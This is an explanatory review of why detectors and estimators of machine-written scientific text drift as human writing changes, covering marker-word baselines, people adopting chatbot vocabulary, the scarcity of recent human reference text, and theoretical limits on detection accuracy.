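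The detector's false positive rate rose from 14.1% on human sentences from 2010 to 26.6% on those from 2020. Its scores for machine text barely changed over the same years.

The mixture estimator drifted too. On sentences written entirely by humans, it estimated a machine-written share of 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020. A change in how often people use a word can cause this error. Suppose a word appears in 2% of human sentences in the old reference text and in 6% of model sentences. If people start using it in 2.5% of sentences, the estimator reports a machine-written share of (2.5 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 12.5%, even though no model wrote any of them.

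These error rates are higher than one would expect for a whole manuscript, because a single sentence holds little evidence and the classifier was small and trained on little text. Some of the drift may also come from subject matter, since computer science made up a growing share of arXiv during that decade, but a paper can be wrongly flagged whatever the cause.

Elazar and Antoniak corrected their figures using the estimator's false share on papers from 2020 to 2022, which was 1.9% for computer-science papers other than reviews. If that share had since grown by about 1.3 points a year, the average in the simulation, it would have reached roughly 7% by 2025, and their corrected estimate for that year would fall from 18.9% to about 14.5%.

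Ren and colleagues' adaptive method, which learns from unlabelled submissions, held up better. For this test, they gave it known machine text to start from instead of known human text. It correctly identified 90.2% of human sentences from 2010 and 89.8% from 2020. A version that also learned from the 2010 human abstracts fell from 91.1% to 85.9%.

Although stable, the reversed method caught less machine text than the ordinary classifier. The test was also easier than real use, because the known machine text came from the same four models and the same prompt as the machine text in the unlabelled batch. In practice, a developer has to guess which models and prompts authors use. So the method can work with either current machine text or recent human text, but Ren and colleagues did not test it with human and machine writing changing at once.

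They then trained both kinds of detector on 2020 text and applied them to arXiv abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The ordinary classifiers estimated an increase in model use more than three times as large as the adaptive method's. Pangram's estimate was close to the adaptive one. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the true figure is nearer the lower estimates, and that a large, professionally trained detector can handle the drift for now.

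The simulation supports that reading, but the agreement between the adaptive method and Pangram is weaker evidence than it seems. Both tend to miss machine text, Pangram especially when a model only polished the prose. If they miss the same texts, their totals will agree but both will be too low.

### How far a small error in the baseline moves a marker count

Marker counts also depend on old human text, which supplies the baseline, the share of papers that would have contained a marker word without language models. If 95% of papers contain a marker and the baseline is 91%, the estimated share of machine-assisted papers is

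$$\frac{0.95-0.91}{1-0.91}=44\%$$

With a baseline of 93%, it is 0.02/0.07, or 29%.

British papers in the study by Holzwarth and colleagues come close to this example. The share containing at least one of the 251 marker words rose from 91% in 2022 to 95% in 2025. The published estimate for 2025 is 28%, which implies a baseline of about 93%. This baseline is higher than the 2022 level because use of these words was already rising before ChatGPT, and the researchers projected that the rise would continue. If they had assumed that human use stayed at its 2022 level, their estimate would have been 44%.

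The next table shows the effect of assuming that human authors took up the words slightly faster than the trend predicts. The baselines are approximate because they are calculated from rounded published figures.

| Full papers | With a marker word, 2022 | With a marker word, 2025 | Baseline for 2025 | Estimate | Estimate if the baseline is two points higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
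| United Kingdom | 91% | 95% | 93% | 28% | about 0% |
| Whole collection | 83% | 95% | 84% | 68% | 63% |
| South Korea | 72% | 96% | 73% | 85% | 84% |

A two-point error would reduce the British estimate to zero but barely change the South Korean one. The published standard error for the United Kingdom is seven points, which accounts for scatter around the trend line but is based on the assumption that human writing would have kept following that line until 2025.

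A modest change in human vocabulary could raise the baseline by two points. If marker words occurred independently in human papers, authors would have to use them only about 13% more often to raise the share of papers with at least one from 93% to 95%. In practice the words cluster, because some authors hardly ever use them, so the increase would probably have to be larger.

### Whether people take up the models' words

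Unscripted speech can show whether people have absorbed this vocabulary, because speakers have to come up with a word like "delve" themselves, whereas an author can paste it into a paper without having thought of it.

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) transcribed podcasts for a study they have since extended to April 2026. They used a classifier to pick out unscripted conversation, which left 824,634 episodes. For each word, they built a comparison from words that ChatGPT does not favour and whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. The gap between the word's use and the comparison estimates ChatGPT's effect.

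In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above its comparison level between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts and not at all in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common in the science and technology podcasts. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with an earlier, false release date for ChatGPT.

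Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the comparison level in science and technology podcasts and 30% below it in business podcasts. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI, and that newer models used it less. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

They also ran an experiment with 496 native English speakers. Each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had told to use one synonym over another, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment took one session, so it cannot show how long the habit lasts.

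The evidence for scientific writing is less direct. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* tracked 638,937 preprints up to April 2026 and fitted each text feature with a linear trend that could jump and change slope in November 2022. "Across" and "align" kept rising faster than before in all four preprint collections, while "delve" and "insight" rose and then declined.

As a check, the study also tested earlier break dates and often found changes there too, because scientific prose was already drifting. But the change at November 2022 was the largest in 19 of 20 comparisons. The study doesn't attribute the changes to language models, since translation software, editorial habits and fashion could all contribute. It also can't separate a model's edits from an author's own new habits. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* points out that once a word has entered speech, it can reach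 a paper even if the author didn't use a model.

Holzwarth and colleagues concede that their projection becomes less reliable the further it runs past 2022. People may copy the models' style or deliberately avoid it, and the researchers say it is unclear which effect is stronger. Copying would make their estimates too high, and avoidance would make them too low. They argue that changes in human vocabulary are "smaller and slower" than the effect of editing papers directly with a model.

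*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found only a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech but sharp spikes in writing, and concludes that people's use of AI tools probably drives most of the written increase. The comparison supports this at least for rare words such as "delve". The share of papers from the publisher MDPI containing the word grew about tenfold between 2022 and 2024, from 0.5% to 4.9%. If authors had taken up the word at the same rate as podcasters, human use would account for a share of 0.7%.

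The reply is weaker for common words. A 44% rise in human use hardly matters when a word initially appears in 0.5% of papers, but a much smaller rise across 251 fairly common words could account for the whole British estimate. The 89% estimate for biomedical papers also comes from a large set of fairly common words. Nobody has measured how much more scientists now use these words when writing without a model.

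### Why recent human text is scarce

Researchers could easily solve all of these problems if they had enough recent papers that people wrote alone. They would retrain the classifier, reset its threshold and replace the projected baseline with a measured one. But they can rely on a paper's date to show that people wrote it alone only if it predates ChatGPT.

Older comparison text is also becoming outdated. Miletić and Falk compared language-processing papers from 2020–2022 with those from mid-2023 to 2024, and found that 13% of the roughly 72,000 words the two periods share had become significantly more or less common. Some of these are style words that models use unusually often. Others, such as "prompt", reflect a change in research topics that would have happened regardless of how people wrote their papers.

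Filtering recent papers with a detector doesn't produce reliable comparison text. A detector that wrongly flags a new human style would remove the papers needed to correct this error, and it would keep any machine text it misses.

Ren and colleagues, who also asked prominent companies in the field, know of no way to get reliable comparison text except to pay people to write it. This is expensive, because a developer who wanted to show that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.1% would need about 3,000 new texts with no false flags. Someone would also have to make sure that the writers did not use a model. Paid writing also differs from ordinary writing, since a scientist who writes an abstract to order under supervision is not reporting their own results to a journal. Ren and colleagues expect companies to manage the cost better than academic researchers with lightweight detectors.

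Other sources could supply some text, each with a weakness:

- **Manuscripts with a full revision history.** A record of a draft growing sentence by sentence over weeks is good evidence of human work, though an author can also retype a model's text, and those who keep and share such records may not be typical.
- **Peer reviews by people who agreed not to use a model**, as one group of ICML reviewers did in 2026, though some of them broke the rule.
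- **Unscripted speech.** It shows which words people have taken up, so it could warn that a baseline is moving, but it can't replace scientific prose as training text.

A small amount of hidden machine text in a reference collection can make a detector miss much of the machine text it should catch. Suppose that a developer has 1,000 texts believed to be human and sets the threshold so that the detector flags the ten highest-scoring ones, a nominal false positive rate of 1%. If 20 of the texts are in fact machine-written and score highest, the threshold falls in the middle of their scores, and the detector will miss about half of all similar machine text. Older reference text can avoid this contamination, but it causes false accusations when human writing has since changed.

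Mirror text has a related problem. Developers who ask a model to rewrite recent abstracts will sometimes give it abstracts that a model has already written. Ren and colleagues accepted such double rewrites in their experiments on 2023 and 2025 papers, since the result is machine text either way. But the original abstracts serve as the human half of each pair, so any that a model wrote are mislabeled.

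### A limit on every detector

Even with perfect reference text, a detector can only use the differences that exist between human and machine text. Total variation distance (TV) measures how large those differences are. It is 0 if people produce each text as often as models do, and 1 if no text could come from both.

Suppose that a detector labels a set of texts $S$ "human". It is right about the share $H(S)$ of human texts that fall into the set, and about the share $1-M(S)$ of machine texts that fall outside it. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is

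$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{H(S)-M(S)}{2}\ \le\ \frac{1+\text{TV}}{2}$$

because TV is defined as the largest difference between $H(S)$ and $M(S)$ that any set can give. This is the limit that Schnell expresses as an unavoidable average error, in another form.

Suppose "crucial" appears in 60% of machine abstracts and 40% of human ones, and the abstracts don't otherwise differ. The total variation distance (TV) between the two groups is then 0.2. The best rule is to flag every abstract that contains the word, which correctly classifies 60% of each group. No detector could have a higher average accuracy across the two groups, because the maximum is (1 + TV)/2, or 60% here.

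Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a matching limit on AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC}\ \le\ \frac{1}{2}+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

When the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's area under the ROC curve can be at most 68%. Its detection rate also cannot exceed its false positive rate plus the TV, so a detector that flags 1% of human texts would catch at most 21% of machine ones. Catching 90% at that false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

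They are pessimistic because they assume that better models imitate people more closely, so that TV shrinks and detection eventually fails. They tested this with four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and found that text from the larger versions was closer to human web text. To make the calculation possible, they sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. This discards nearly everything a detector uses, so the true distances were probably much larger. GPT-2 was also trained only to continue web text, whereas companies train chat models to answer in a particular style, which can make their output less like ordinary human prose.

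Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but dispute the conclusion. Total variation distance (TV) depends on how much text the detector sees, so weak evidence from each sentence can add up to strong evidence over many sentences. For example, suppose some feature appears in 60% of machine sentences and 40% of human ones, independently from sentence to sentence. A detector could then classify a text by whether most of its sentences have that feature.

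| Sentences in the text | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% |
| 9 | 73% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the amount of text needed to tell human from machine writing grows in proportion to $1/\text{TV}^2$, where TV is the total variation distance between the two sources. If a new model halves the distance per sentence, a detector needs about four times as much text to do equally well. Unless the two sources are identical, a detector can tell them apart given enough text. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, calls this result a "hidden possibility" and presents it alongside the pessimistic one.

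In tests on news and Wikipedia passages, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it had two independent passages from the same source instead of one. Paraphrasing the machine text lowered detection by about 15%, but longer texts were still easier to detect.

The reply is of limited use to an editor, who cannot ask for a longer abstract. Sentences by one author also resemble each other, so each new one adds less evidence than is assumed in the table. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to such dependent text and find that detection requires more of it. They also assume that a single source produced the whole sample, while many papers mix human sentences with machine-edited ones.

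Longer text doesn't remove the error caused by outdated reference text either. Suppose that human use of the feature in the table rises from 40% to 44% of sentences and the detector's rule stays the same. On 25 sentences, the false positive rate rises from 15% to 27%. On 101 sentences, it rises from 2% to 11%, which is lower but still five times the rate the developer measured. If human use ever passed 50%, more text would make a false accusation more likely.

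For a whole collection, an estimator using the same feature would count the four-point drift as a machine-written share of 4/20, or 20%. If newer models used the feature in only 50% of sentences, the same drift would produce an estimate of 40%. Estimates therefore depend more on knowing exactly how people write now as models come closer to human prose.

The TV between human text and text that current models write with an ordinary prompt is still large. Any detector's balanced accuracy gives a minimum for TV by the same formula. Estevanell-Valladares and colleagues' simple word-weight classifier labeled 97.2% of abstracts correctly, so the TV between their human and GPT-4.1 abstracts is at least 0.94. With a distance this large, recent detectors fail mostly because they were trained on the wrong text, and better training can fix this.

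It is unclear whether the distance between human and machine writing will stay large. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which models fine-tuned to imitate a particular author evaded Pangram 97% of the time. This is a weakness in one detector, and retraining might fix it, but companies now tune models specifically to evade detection. Chakraborty and colleagues doubt that a model could ever match human writing exactly, because people write in so many different ways. The distance can also shrink if people keep picking up the models' words.
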